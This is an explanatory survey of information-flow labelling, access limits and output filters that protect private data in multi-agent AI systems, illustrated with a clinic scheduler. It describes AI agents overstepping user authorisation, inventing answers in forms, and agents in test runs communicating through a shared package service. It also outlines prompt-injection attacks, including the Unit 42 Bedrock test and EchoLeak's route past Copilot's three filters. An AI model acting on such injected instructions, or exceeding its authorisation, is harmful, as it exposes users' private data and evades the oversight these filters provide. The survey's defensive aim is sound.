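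An attacker may not need to give any instruction, though. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that contains the attacker's account number, so the planner can follow the user's request exactly and still pay the attacker.

Willison credits CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, with addressing a flaw in the two-model design. CaMeL's planner writes the whole task as a program before it reads any data. An interpreter then runs the program, using the reader to extract values from untrusted text. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these records against that tool's policy. For example, a policy might require a payment's account number to come from a trusted source.

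Girrens and Wang point out that this protection depends on somebody writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. Writing the program in advance also makes some tasks difficult. If a user asks an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, the planner can't know which tools to call until it has learned something about the list.

### Hidden variables and restricted answers

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planner choose each step after the previous one has finished. FIDES hides a result only when reading it would make the label on the planner's context stricter. If an email's date is trustworthy but its text is not, the planner sees the date and a variable name in place of the text.

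The planner can pass a hidden variable to a tool without reading its value. The software fills in the value and checks its label before making the call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software to one server but must not use the key anywhere else. A hidden variable could help because an agent that handles only the variable's name can't copy the key into a message, and the software can refuse to send the key to any other server.

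When the planner needs to know something about the hidden data, it can ask the reader a question and require the answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The answer's label records this format as well as its secrecy and trust, and FIDES ranks the formats by how much information they can carry. A policy can therefore let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text but not on free text from the same source.

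Suppose a user asks FIDES to look for a meeting request in three emails and add any meeting to the calendar:

1. The planner fetches the emails, and the software hides their text.
2. The planner asks the reader whether any of them requests a meeting, allowing only yes or no.
3. The planner reads the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the reader to extract the details, which stay hidden.
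5. The planner passes the hidden details to the calendar tool.

A hostile email could still cause a false "yes" or put the wrong date in the calendar, but it can influence the planner's choice of tools through only one bit.

### What FIDES guarantees

Ordinary code checks every tool call before FIDES makes it. One rule allows consequential actions only if the decision and the data behind them are trusted. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

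Costa and colleagues prove that tracking labels in this way can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take a fixed sequence of steps and let g be its effect on the stored data. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are two possible starting states that differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) = g(d₂) in every part that the observer can see.

This guarantee is weaker than noninterference because it compares the two states only under the same sequence of steps. Suppose an agent orders a glucose test for diabetic patients and for nobody else. The sequence with the test and the sequence without it can each satisfy the condition, but anyone who sees whether the agent ordered the test can infer the diagnosis. Costa and colleagues accept this weakness because noninterference would bar an agent from almost any publicly visible action after reading a secret. Their guarantee also does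 not cover timing or the length of network messages.

Labels also protect only the routes the software checks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that, in the OpenAI incident of July 2026, agents in separate test runs communicated through a shared service meant for downloading software packages.

### Safety and task completion

The AgentDojo results show what the rules prevented and what they cost. Task completion is for runs without attacks.

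| Agent, using GPT-4o | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues excluded from the attack counts the cases they thought the benchmark had scored wrongly. Hiding data stopped most attacks, but only the label checks stopped them all. With the checks on, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four areas, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent. The ordinary agent did better on travel tasks because many travel tools were allowed to act on untrusted data.

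The rules were meant to block some of the lost tasks, such as banking tasks that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In others, GPT-4o confused the variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES scored 16 points higher than the ordinary agent under the same checks.

The conditions favoured the defence because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real clinic would have to work out in advance which fields an attacker could reach. The runs also hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential, and didn't use restricted answers. The results are therefore good evidence about how the defence handles hostile instructions, but weak evidence about whether it would keep a diagnosis from a scheduler.

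Newer models resist these attacks much better. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, tested four 2026 models on AgentDojo's chat tasks, and all four resisted all 105 attacks without any label checks. Their system, ELBA, gives each agent a label that becomes stricter as the agent reads. An agent can have a sub-agent read untrusted text and return a result that the parent agent passes on without opening. Unlike Willison's reader, the sub-agent keeps its tools, but it can do less with them after reading something untrusted.

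To test ELBA against a stronger attacker, Zhou and colleagues forced every sub-agent that read a planted instruction to adopt that instruction as its task. Without label checks, 16–42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the checks, none succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. ELBA still completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies.

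Girrens and Wang found a similar drawback in SPA, which writes its whole plan before using any tool. Turning on label checks reduced its completion rate on AgentDojo tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside information. SPA also keeps labels on the results it stores for later requests, and its planner receives only a description of each stored result. At the clinic, this would protect the shared memory, which a message filter doesn't cover.

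### The clinic with labels

Suppose the clinic adopts a system like FIDES, with the scheduling agent as the planner and an isolated reader in place of the records agent. The clinic gives the contents of the patient's file these labels:

| Item in the file | Who may read it | Trusted? | What the scheduler sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free times | Scheduler and doctor | Yes | The times |
| Diagnosis | Doctor | Yes | A variable name |
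| PIN | Identity-check program | Yes | A variable name |
| Note from the web form | Scheduler and doctor | No | A variable name |

The scheduler can pass on hidden items without reading them. It can have the software send the diagnosis to the doctor's agent, and the label check will allow this because the doctor may read it. The same check would stop the scheduler from sending it to the agent that handles reminders. The scheduler can also pass the PIN to the identity-check program.

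The scheduler gives the reader the free times and the diagnosis, and asks which of the eight slots suits the patient. The software restricts the answer to those slots. The answer takes the joined labels of everything the reader has read, so at first only the doctor may read it. The clinic must therefore write a rule that releases the slot to the scheduler. This is declassification, the deliberate release of some information derived from restricted data.

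The PIN never entered the reader's context, so the released slot satisfies noninterference for the PIN as long as nothing else the reader saw depends on the PIN. The reader didn't see the note from the web form either, so an instruction in the note to favour slot 8 can't affect the choice.

The diagnosis can still leak, because the reader has read it and the released slot is a message from that reader, filtered by a fixed format. By the earlier calculation, the slot can carry 3 bits, which is more than enough for a yes-or-no diagnosis. The design keeps the PIN from leaking and limits the leak to one known release of limited size, but it can't eliminate the leak while the diagnosis affects the choice of slot.

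The clinic's rule for releasing answers should specify which questions are permitted as well as the form of the answer. Costa and colleagues reason that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry a hostile instruction, so a planner can usually act on one safely. But that yes or no may reveal everything the clinic wants to protect. If the rule released every yes-or-no answer, the scheduler could ask whether the patient has diabetes.

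The labels don't count answers either. Joining two identical labels gives the same label, so ten yes-or-no answers together get the same label as one, although they can carry ten bits. The clinic would have to keep a separate count for each patient. Costa and colleagues say their system could be extended to check a policy against everything the agent has done so far, and such a policy could include the count.

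A clinic could also ask a person to approve each release. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an option but warns that people can misunderstand a permission request and approve something harmful.

### Relaxing labels by tracing influence

Many of an agent's messages don't depend on the diagnosis even if the agent has read it. If software could identify those messages, it could give them less strict labels, and the agent could do more of its work.

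Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 that, as Costa and colleagues describe it, looks for a subset of the messages in the context that is enough to produce a similar response. It then regenerates the response from that subset alone, and the new response takes only the subset's labels.

The new response can't copy anything from the messages left out, but the choice of which messages to leave out may depend on their contents. Suppose the diagnosis changes the best slot only for diabetic patients. The method would drop the diagnosis for other patients and release their slots, but it would keep the strict label for diabetic patients and withhold theirs. The scheduler could then infer diabetes from a missing reply, much as an observer could learn a PIN from a filter that blocks messages containing it.

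*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which traces influence after an agent has finished. It uses the agent's logs to map where data came from and where it went, including data that the agent stored and retrieved in a later session. For each sensitive tool call, it checks for copied or reworded content from an untrusted source. If it finds none, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call if neutral text had replaced the source. This second test could also be applied to the clinic's slot number, which contains no wording to match.

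Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which involved a real flow from a source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. A FIDES-based baseline missed 92 and raised 106.

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for. Many of the baseline's false alarms are expected from conservative labels, which record that data *may* have influenced an action. 40 of the baseline's 92 misses came from four agent frameworks in which it flagged nothing, so it may not have been working properly with them.

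Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved content that the agents had reworded repeatedly or retrieved from memory. Cai and colleagues excluded steganography, so the figures don't cover agents that communicate in code. An audit that misses about one flow in 15 is useful for finding leaks but is weak grounds for relaxing the label on a diagnosis. NeuroTaint also runs too late to stop a message.

### Checking messages against the records an agent has read

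Provenance, the record of where data came from, can also help a filter recognise a reworded disclosure. The detectors in the office experiments often failed because they had to infer which values were private. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested FlowSeal, a system that gives its checker the original records.

FlowSeal's software keeps a list of the protected records that an agent has read. When the agent tries to write or share something, the software checks who will receive it. If the receiver is neither approved nor banned, a separate language model compares the outgoing text with those records and replies "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". This second model doesn't see the agent's conversation, so a persuasive request to the agent doesn't reach the second model directly.

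Shim and colleagues tested three ways of getting an honest agent to disclose private facts without obviously asking for them. In one, the requester gave the agent a mix of true and false records and asked it to delete the false ones, so the remaining records revealed the truth. Another presented the disclosure as shared work, and the third split the request and the disclosure between two channels.

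The table shows the share of private items that leaked under a prompt telling the agent to obtain consent, and under FlowSeal.

| Approach | Consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting false records | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Agents using FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for those using the consent prompt. However, in tests where disclosure was correct because the data's owner would agree if asked, agents using FlowSeal disclosed 32.7% of the requested items, compared with between 61% and 86% for the other defences tested. They disclosed less mainly because they asked for consent less often.

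FlowSeal's labels are not enough on their own, so it depends on a language-model filter to decide what it can declassify. When Shim and colleagues replaced this filter with a rule that always answered "BLOCKED", FlowSeal completed no harmless tasks in the main test. When the rule always answered "SAFE", leakage in the shared-work test rose to 24.9%. Rewording is still the filter's main weakness.

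The checker has also read the secrets, so it has the same weakness as a filter that knows the patient's PIN. It returns a single word to avoid revealing details, but a requester may still be able to see whether a message arrived.

Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES. They write that FIDES's language model enforces the policies, but Costa and colleagues describe ordinary code that checks the labels before each tool call.

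### Models that the clinic cannot inspect

A developer can use strict labels with a closed commercial model, because the software can label the model's inputs and outputs without access to its internals. Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o and o1 in this way. Relaxing a label is harder, because it requires evidence that a particular input didn't affect the output.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three directions for research. Software could estimate how much information an output carries about each input. It could also remove or change an input and measure how the model's actions change. Finally, researchers could study the model's internal workings and build a simpler description of them that software can track. This last approach requires access to the model's internals, which a clinic renting a commercial model normally doesn't have.

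The clinic could still remove the diagnosis and run the model again, but one comparison would show little, because the output can change even when the input doesn't. Suppose the diagnosis raises the chance that the model picks slot 1 from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the clinic would need nearly 400 runs with the diagnosis and as many without it. Detecting a smaller effect could take many more. The result would also apply only to that file and that version of the model, which the provider may replace.

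With an open-weight model, the clinic could calculate the effect directly, at least if the model answers without writing out its reasoning first. It would compute the probability of each of the eight slots with and without the diagnosis in the context, much as Bhardwaj and colleagues did when they compared possible PINs. If the probabilities were the same for every diagnosis the patient might have, the slot would reveal no more about the diagnosis in the file than the free times already do.

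## Trials that bear on limiting access or checking outputs

Labels work only if somebody decides in advance which agent may read what. A clinic that runs one kind of task can do this, but a personal assistant may book a restaurant one day and prepare for a doctor's appointment the next, which require different data. Some researchers have therefore let a language model choose the data for each task, while others have left the agent's access unchanged and checked what it was about to send.

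### A selector that outsiders cannot reach

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) studied an assistant that holds a user's personal data and answers questions from outsiders. An outsider can manipulate such an assistant by misrepresenting the situation. In one example, a restaurant taking a booking claims that aliens are invading and that the assistant must reveal the user's age to save the Earth.

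Their defence uses two models:

1. Before the conversation starts, a selector reads the task and the user's data, and picks out the fields that the task needs.
2. A second model talks to the outsider and reads only those fields.

Nothing the outsider writes reaches the selector, so a manipulated conversation can extract only what the selector has already passed on.

The researchers invented 20 users with 26 personal details each and gave the assistant eight tasks. Each question asked for one detail. In the table, "useful" is the share of appropriate questions that the assistant answered correctly, and "protected" is the share of inappropriate questions for which it did not reveal the private detail. The figures come from an easier set of 20 details and six tasks.

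| Model | What the talking agent holds | Useful / protected, ordinary conversation | Useful / protected, manipulated conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Everything | 98.9% / 94.4% | 98.2% / 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra | Selected data | 88.7% / 97.2% | 87.3% / 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | Everything | 74.1% / 95.7% | 98.7% / 37.6% |
| Gemini Pro | Selected data | 65.5% / 97.6% | 81.6% / 92.0% |
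| GPT-4 | Everything | 79.6% / 93.8% | 100.0% / 31.4% |
| GPT-4 | Selected data | 78.9% / 97.0% | 88.9% / 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | Everything | 87.1% / 88.9% | 96.4% / 34.8% |
| Mistral Large | Selected data | 83.2% / 95.7% | 89.6% / 90.9% |

In ordinary conversations, the selector improved protection by 2 to 7 points and reduced the assistant's usefulness by 1 to 10 points. In manipulated conversations, it improved protection by more than 50 points for every model. These models are several generations old, and current ones may resist such crude stories, but the advantage of the design is that it doesn't depend on the talking agent resisting them.

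The protection depends on how well the selector chooses what to withhold. On the full set of details and tasks, the selector withheld 90% of the private details. It withheld every Social Security number and list of medications, but only half of the ages and 40% of the exercise habits. When the task description named only a general area, such as health care, the selector withheld 57% of private details, and protection in ordinary conversations fell from 96.8% to 68.6%.

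The details that remain can also reveal the ones withheld, for example when an email address contains the user's name. When the researchers replaced the multiple-choice questions with open ones, protection under manipulation fell from 93.2% to 84.2%. Some of that drop may not reflect leakage, because the open questions gave credit only for a refusal. The selector never passed on whether the user had a pet, yet the score for that detail was 30%, presumably because the assistant guessed or made something up.

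The labels for what counts as private also came from a model, Gemini Ultra. It labeled holiday preferences as appropriate to share in a job interview because an employer might need to plan shifts.

### Later work on choosing the data

The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) calls access control the primary protection for agents' data, because it limits exposure before any leak can occur. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) cites AirGapAgent as one approach to selecting the data an agent can access. It describes working out what data a task requires from a user's everyday language as a remaining challenge.

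*Minim* (2026) describes a selector that can replace a sensitive item with a vaguer version before the agent sees it, rather than showing it in full or removing it. When the system removed all such items instead, its score for preserving the inputs that tasks depend on fell from 99.3% to 96.5%, because it lost things like address forms and login codes. There is little evidence that the vaguer versions protect privacy, however, since showing the same items in full raised the leakage score only from 0.1010 to 0.1014.

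Choosing items one at a time can also fail when items that are harmless alone reveal something sensitive together. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues built 288 cases in which no single conversation revealed a sensitive fact about the user but the whole history did. For example, one conversation might give the date of an appointment, another its booking code, and a third the meaning of the code. The agent then did an ordinary task that didn't require the sensitive fact, with instructions not to volunteer private information.

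Six memory systems each chose up to five stored items for the agent to read. The agent stated the full sensitive fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 22.9% when it read the whole history and 0% when it read none of it. The best system, LangMem, and the worst, A-Mem, differed mainly in how often they gave the agent all the sensitive details (60.2% and 100% of trials). When they did, the agent disclosed the fact about equally often (13.8% and 14.4%). These rates come from one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which completed only about one task in six even with the whole history.

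### Dividing a meeting summary among several agents

In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues varied what each agent in a chain could see. They used ConfAIde, a benchmark with 20 fictional meetings. In each, three people discuss some public business and a secret about a colleague, who joins later. The system must write a summary for everyone that includes the public business and omits the secret.

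An extractor lists what happened, a checker sorts the events into public and private, and a writer produces the summary. In the two-agent version, the extractor also sorts the events. The researchers varied whether the writer received only the public events or all the events with the private ones marked, and whether it also received the transcript. The writer's access is actually limited only when it receives just the public events and no transcript. The table shows how often the summary leaked the secret, then how often it omitted public information.

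| What the writer read | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One agent: the transcript | 29.5% / 23.5% | 23.0% / 12.0% |
| One agent, working in steps: the transcript | 3.0% / 27.5% | 2.0% / 32.5% |
| Three agents: marked events and the transcript | 24.0% / 23.5% | 5.0% / 20.0% |
| Three agents: marked events | 13.0% / 23.5% | 8.5% / 10.0% |
| Three agents: public events and the transcript | 3.0% / 19.5% | 15.0% / 9.0% |
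| Three agents: public events | 9.0% / 26.0% | 15.0% / 8.5% |
| Two agents: public events | 0.5% / 47.0% | 12.0% / 13.0% |

Llama's leakage was lowest, at 0.5%, with the access limit, but nearly half of those summaries omitted public information. With GPT-4o, writers with limited access leaked more often than the writer in the three-agent setup, which saw everything with the private events marked. A writer with limited access can still leak a secret if an earlier agent mistakes it for public information, and is unlikely to catch the mistake without the transcript or a warning label. The GPT-4o comparison is uncertain because the test had only 20 meetings and the margin of error on the 15% figures is about 7 percentage points.

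Older models lost more information. In the 2025 version of *1-2-3 Check*, taking the transcript away from a writer that received only public events raised omissions from 23% to 51% with GPT-4 and from 36% to 91.5% with Llama-3-70B. Leakage also rose slightly. In one failure with two agents, the extractor classified a surprise party for Kate as public, and the writer announced it in a summary addressed to everyone, including Kate.

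A single agent told to list the events, sort them and then write leaked in only 2% or 3% of cases, so separate agents were not needed to reduce leakage. The single agent omitted more public information than most of the three-agent arrangements, so dividing the work mainly made the summary more complete. The explicit sorting step may matter because recognising a secret and withholding it are different tasks. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite research in which models correctly identified sensitive content 98% of the time but still leaked it in about a third of interactions.

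Li, Sun and colleagues also tried three agents on PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which agents send emails and other messages. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the share of actions that preserved privacy rose by 15 to 19 points, while average helpfulness fell only from 2.56 to 2.53 out of 3. OpenAI's o3 preserved privacy in more than 92% of its actions, but its helpfulness was below 1.6.

### Forms that ask for missing information

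*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that fill in web forms. The user gives the agent a summary with the details for a job application, a product return, a travel booking or a medical form. The summary lacks one required detail, which the agent can find in records the user didn't offer, such as an order history or a list of family contacts. The form also has optional fields, with notes suggesting that extra information might help.

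The researchers tested three agent frameworks and six main models. They scored disclosure of the user's own data by combining how many kinds of private information the agent submitted with how sensitive they were. For other people's data, the score was the share of those people's details that the agent submitted. Among runs that completed the task, the average score was 36.2% for the user's data and 38.6% for other people's, or about 37% overall. These averages are not the share of runs with a disclosure.

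The researchers also tested two sets of instructions based on least privilege, the principle that an agent should use only what its task requires. The gentler set advised the agent to rely on the summary. The stricter set listed what the agent could use and submit, and told it to leave other fields blank. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Completed without disclosure | Completed tasks with disclosure |
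|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral form, all the task records | 62.0% | 29.7% | 52% |
| Persuasive form, complete summary | 59.1% | 31.1% | 47% |
| Persuasive form, one detail missing | 41.1% | 10.3% | 75% |
| The same, with gentle instructions | 38.3% | 20.8% | 46% |
| The same, with strict instructions | 29.8% | 23.3% | 22% |

Cheong and colleagues write in their introduction that disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks under the strict instructions, but their results imply about 22%. The 77% seems to be the share of all runs that failed or disclosed something. They also give two disclosure rates for tasks completed without the instructions, 41.1% and 52.8%. With either figure, the strict instructions made disclosure much rarer among completed tasks, but they also left more tasks unfinished.

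The agent could open the private records throughout the experiment, so the results don't show how well an access limit works. In the medical task, strict instructions eliminated disclosure, but agents still often opened the records they had been told not to use. Blocking access to those records would have kept their contents out of the agents' context.

Limiting access would not have supplied the missing detail, though, so an agent would still have had to leave the field blank, ask the user or invent an answer. Some agents invented answers even with access to the records. In the job application, three models guessed an email address in every run, and all of those applications failed. Under strict instructions in the travel booking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote placeholders such as "N/A" in required fields and completed none of the bookings. Bagdasarian and colleagues suggest letting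 the agent ask the user to release one more detail, which would avoid guessing but interrupt the user.

An agent that is given everything it needs can still disclose information from other records if it has access to them. With a complete summary and a neutral form, agents completed 83.3% of tasks and made no improper disclosures in them. When the form was persuasive, about half of the completed tasks included an improper disclosure, even though the summary was still complete.

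### A check just before submission

Cheong and colleagues then added a check without changing the agents' behaviour. Before the form goes to the website, a separate model, GPT-5.5, compares each field with the user's summary. It clears any optional field whose content doesn't follow from the summary, and it always passes required fields.

The check reduced the disclosure score for the user's own data from 32.4% to 1.2%, and for other people's data from 43.9% to 1.4%. Task completion stayed at 65%. This test was narrower than the main experiment, covering three models in one framework with ten runs of each task per model.

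For this check, GPT-5.5 only needs to be told what the user has approved. Unlike RECONS, it doesn't have to recognise private information, so it can clear a family member's phone number without identifying whose it is. It also doesn't read the private records, so what it clears can't depend on a secret that the agent left out of the form.

The completion rate was certain to stay the same, because success depended on the required fields and the check never altered those. This exemption also explains the remaining leaks. GPT-5.4 put an employer's name and a job title into the required field for professional experience, and the check let them through. A website's operator who wanted more information could mark more fields as required. The experiment didn't test this, since the neutral and persuasive forms had the same required fields.

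The task was also unusually well suited to checking, because a form divides a message into labelled parts and the researchers had decided in advance which parts were necessary. Free-form messages between agents have no such labels. If the records agent writes that an early slot would suit a patient who must fast, a checker has to decide whether the reason is necessary and whether it can remove the reason without spoiling the message.

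Blocking whole messages can prevent agents from completing most tasks. *ToolMinimize* (2026) compares privacy safeguards on 90 simulated tasks. When a check blocked every outside request containing highly sensitive data, agents completed only 3% of tasks, because 97% of the tasks involved such data. With a looser version, they completed 37%. The agents followed fixed rules instead of running real models, so these figures reflect the blocking rule more than the agents.

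### Disclosures that a judge passes

Cheong and colleagues measured disclosure of the user's own data by searching for words from the private records, and their scores agreed closely with human judgements. But an agent can reveal a fact without using the expected words. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured such disclosures by giving a shopping agent two versions of the same request that differed only in private background the task didn't need, such as a failed pension or an illness in the family. An observer then saw what the shop would see and had to say which version the agent had read.

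With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the observer was right about 78% of the time, and 81% when the agent had privacy instructions. A judge then removed every episode in which the agent disclosed a private fact. In the remaining episodes, the observer was still right roughly 62% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agent tended to replace private facts with general phrases. For example, after a user mentioned a spouse's gender transition, the agent told the shop's assistant about "a personal transition".

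When trained against explicit mentions of private facts, the agent almost stopped naming them within 16 steps, but the observer could still tell the versions apart until the agent stopped answering the shop's assistant altogether.

He and colleagues instead trained the agent to complete its task while making the two versions hard to tell apart. On tasks that required talking to the shop's assistant, the observer's accuracy fell from about 90% to nearly chance, and task success rose from 58.6% to 83.8%. They report that this worked better than a defence that minimises the agent's data. However, a defence that removed all of the private background would be hard to beat on privacy, because the two versions would then be identical.

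They also separate the leakage that a task requires from the leakage that an agent could avoid. Let S be the private fact, C the information the task needs, and V everything the observer sees. If completing the task means that the observer learns C, then

I(S; V) = I(S; C) + I(S; V | C).

In the clinic example, S could be the diagnosis and C the fact that the patient needs a morning appointment. The first term on the right is what C reveals about the diagnosis, and no safeguard can remove it without preventing the task. The second term is anything more that the agent's messages reveal about the diagnosis. It is zero if the agent reads only C and nothing else connected with the diagnosis. An output check has to reduce the second term after the agent has read the diagnosis, and the shopping results show that checking for explicit disclosures can leave much of it.

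### Who decides, and what a mistake costs

The trials used different tasks and scoring methods, so comparing their percentages doesn't show which safeguard works best. The safeguards can still be compared by how each one makes its decisions and how it fails.

| Safeguard | Who decides what the task needs | What a mistake does | What it can recognise in the output | Cost in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
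| AirGapAgent's selector | A model that reads the task and all the data | Exposes a private detail or withholds a necessary one | Nothing, because it acts earlier | 1 to 10 points fewer useful answers in ordinary conversation |
| Passing on public events only | A model that reads the transcript | Gives the writer a secret labelled as public, or leaves out public business | Nothing, because it acts earlier | Public information missing from 8.5% to 47% of summaries |
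| Strict instructions | The experimenters, in writing | Leaves the agent stuck, or free to ignore the rule | Only what the agent notices itself | Completed tasks fell from 41.1% to 29.8% |
| Submission check | The user's summary and the form's list of required fields | Clears a useful optional detail or passes a private one | Content that the summary doesn't support | None, because it passes every required field |

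An output check doesn't avoid the hardest part of limiting access, because somebody still has to decide what is necessary in every row. Cheong and colleagues' check worked well partly because the user had already written a summary of what the agent could share. A developer with such a summary could instead give the agent access to only that document.

The two safeguards differ more in what happens after a mistake. If a selector withholds something necessary, the task usually stalls or is left incomplete, and a person can release the missing item. If a check passes something private, the receiver has it, and the mistake may go unnoticed. It is just as hard to notice when a selector releases too much, but the talking agent may never disclose the extra detail.

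Having a person approve the finished form would not remove this difference. Cheong and colleagues point out that by then the agent has already read the private records and filled in the fields, so the person is likely to confirm a form that looks complete. They recommend that future defences control which sources an agent can open while it works.

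## What deployed systems do and what has leaked from them

Cloud providers and agent frameworks already offer many of these safeguards. Their documentation shows which messages a filter inspects by default, and security researchers have tested whether some of the filters can be bypassed.

### Filtering every output path

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers in *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* to filter everything an agent sends out: replies to users, messages to other agents, writes to memory, and audit logs. It recommends masking most personal data, so the rest of the message stays usable, and blocking output that contains passwords or private keys.

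The guidance warns against relying on a model to censor itself, because models do repeat private data from their context. It also warns that users work around a filter that masks too much. AWS's memory service removes personal data from long-term records by default, but its short-term memory keeps the original text, including any PIN that an agent saves there.

Filters often cover only some of the messages between agents. AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* describes five levels of maturity, and developers filter every output path only from the third level up. It lists uneven coverage as a common problem but gives no figures. El Yagoubi and colleagues found no filters on internal channels in the frameworks they tested.

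AG2, an open-source framework for building teams of agents, now lets developers filter messages between agents. AG2's *Safeguards* describes rules that each cover messages from one named agent to another. A rule checks for forbidden content with a text pattern or a language model, and blocks the message or masks part of it if it finds any.

In AG2's main example, a planner, a data analyst and an outreach agent work together to text patients with diabetes. A rule masks phone numbers and Social Security numbers in the analyst's messages to the planner, but not names, so the planner can still identify which patients have diabetes. The outreach agent needs the phone numbers to send the texts, but it also receives the Social Security numbers, which it doesn't need.

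AG2 can also apply rules to a tool's output before an agent reads it, which could keep the Social Security numbers from all three agents.

### What agents pass on by default

Developers who use a framework's default settings may share much more than they intend. When one agent hands a conversation to another in OpenAI's agent-building kit, the second agent sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer adds a filter, according to OpenAI's *Handoffs*. The UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, Inspect, has a similar default, although it removes system messages, according to UK AISI's *Multi Agent*. If the clinic's records agent handed over its conversation this way, the scheduler could receive the patient's file itself.

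OpenAI's kit also has output checks, but OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that they run only for the agent that produces the final output. In the clinic, they would check the scheduler's confirmation to the patient but not the records agent's message to the scheduler. Developers can attach separate checks to individual tools.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its sub-agents' contexts separate. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives several reasons for this design, including saving space in the main conversation, limiting tools and controlling costs, but confidentiality is not one of them. A sub-agent inherits all the available tools unless the developer restricts them. Claude Code also has an access limit that stops its file tools from reading outside the project's folders, but the user has to turn it on.

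In Claude Code's auto mode, which runs without routine permission prompts, a classifier checks a sub-agent's task before it starts, its actions while it works, and its final report. Anthropic says Claude Code still delivers a flagged report, with a security warning at the top. The check is meant to catch sub-agents that hostile content has redirected, and the warning may help the parent agent distrust them, but the parent still receives any PIN in the report. The classifier also reviews messages between agents, but its default rules allow messages within the same multi-agent session.

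When Claude Code runs the classifier itself, it withholds the results of tool calls from the classifier. The classifier therefore can't compare a report with the records behind it, but its decisions also can't reveal anything from those records beyond what the agent's actions and report reflect.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. These figures are for actions such as running commands, so they don't show how well the classifier judges a sub-agent's report.

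The first stage alone missed fewer dangerous actions (1.8% of synthetic attempts and 6.6% of real ones) but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic added a slower second stage to reduce those interruptions. Human approval was not a strong alternative, since users accepted 93% of permission prompts.

### A test of a team of agents

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a team of agents on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for building AI applications. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes the test, which used a public sample application where a supervisor agent and three specialist agents give advice on saving energy. The attacker was an ordinary user of the chatbot, and the researchers left Bedrock's optional protections off.

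The attacker could work out what each specialist did, send it instructions through the supervisor, and get it to describe its own instructions and tools. The supervisor's default instructions prohibited it from disclosing such details, but it still described the specialists in general terms. The attacker also got one specialist to create a fraudulent support ticket for a refund.

Bedrock's built-in filter for prompt attacks stopped every attack, and Unit 42 found no flaw in Bedrock itself. The researchers had developed the attacks with the filter off, so the result doesn't show how the filter would perform against attacks designed to get past it. The application was a demonstration in the researchers' own accounts, so no user's private data was at risk.

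### Private data that got past the filters

Researchers designed an attack to get past the filters in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the flaw, which the company Aim Security reported to Microsoft in early 2025. An outsider could send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with private documents, then include private data in a web address that the employee's software opened automatically.

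The attack had to get past three safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it inspected | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Incoming text, for instructions aimed at the AI | Instructions that read like an ordinary business request |
| Link filter | Copilot's answer, for links to outside websites | A link in a different format |
| Browser rule | The site that the software was about to contact | An approved Microsoft service that passed the request on |

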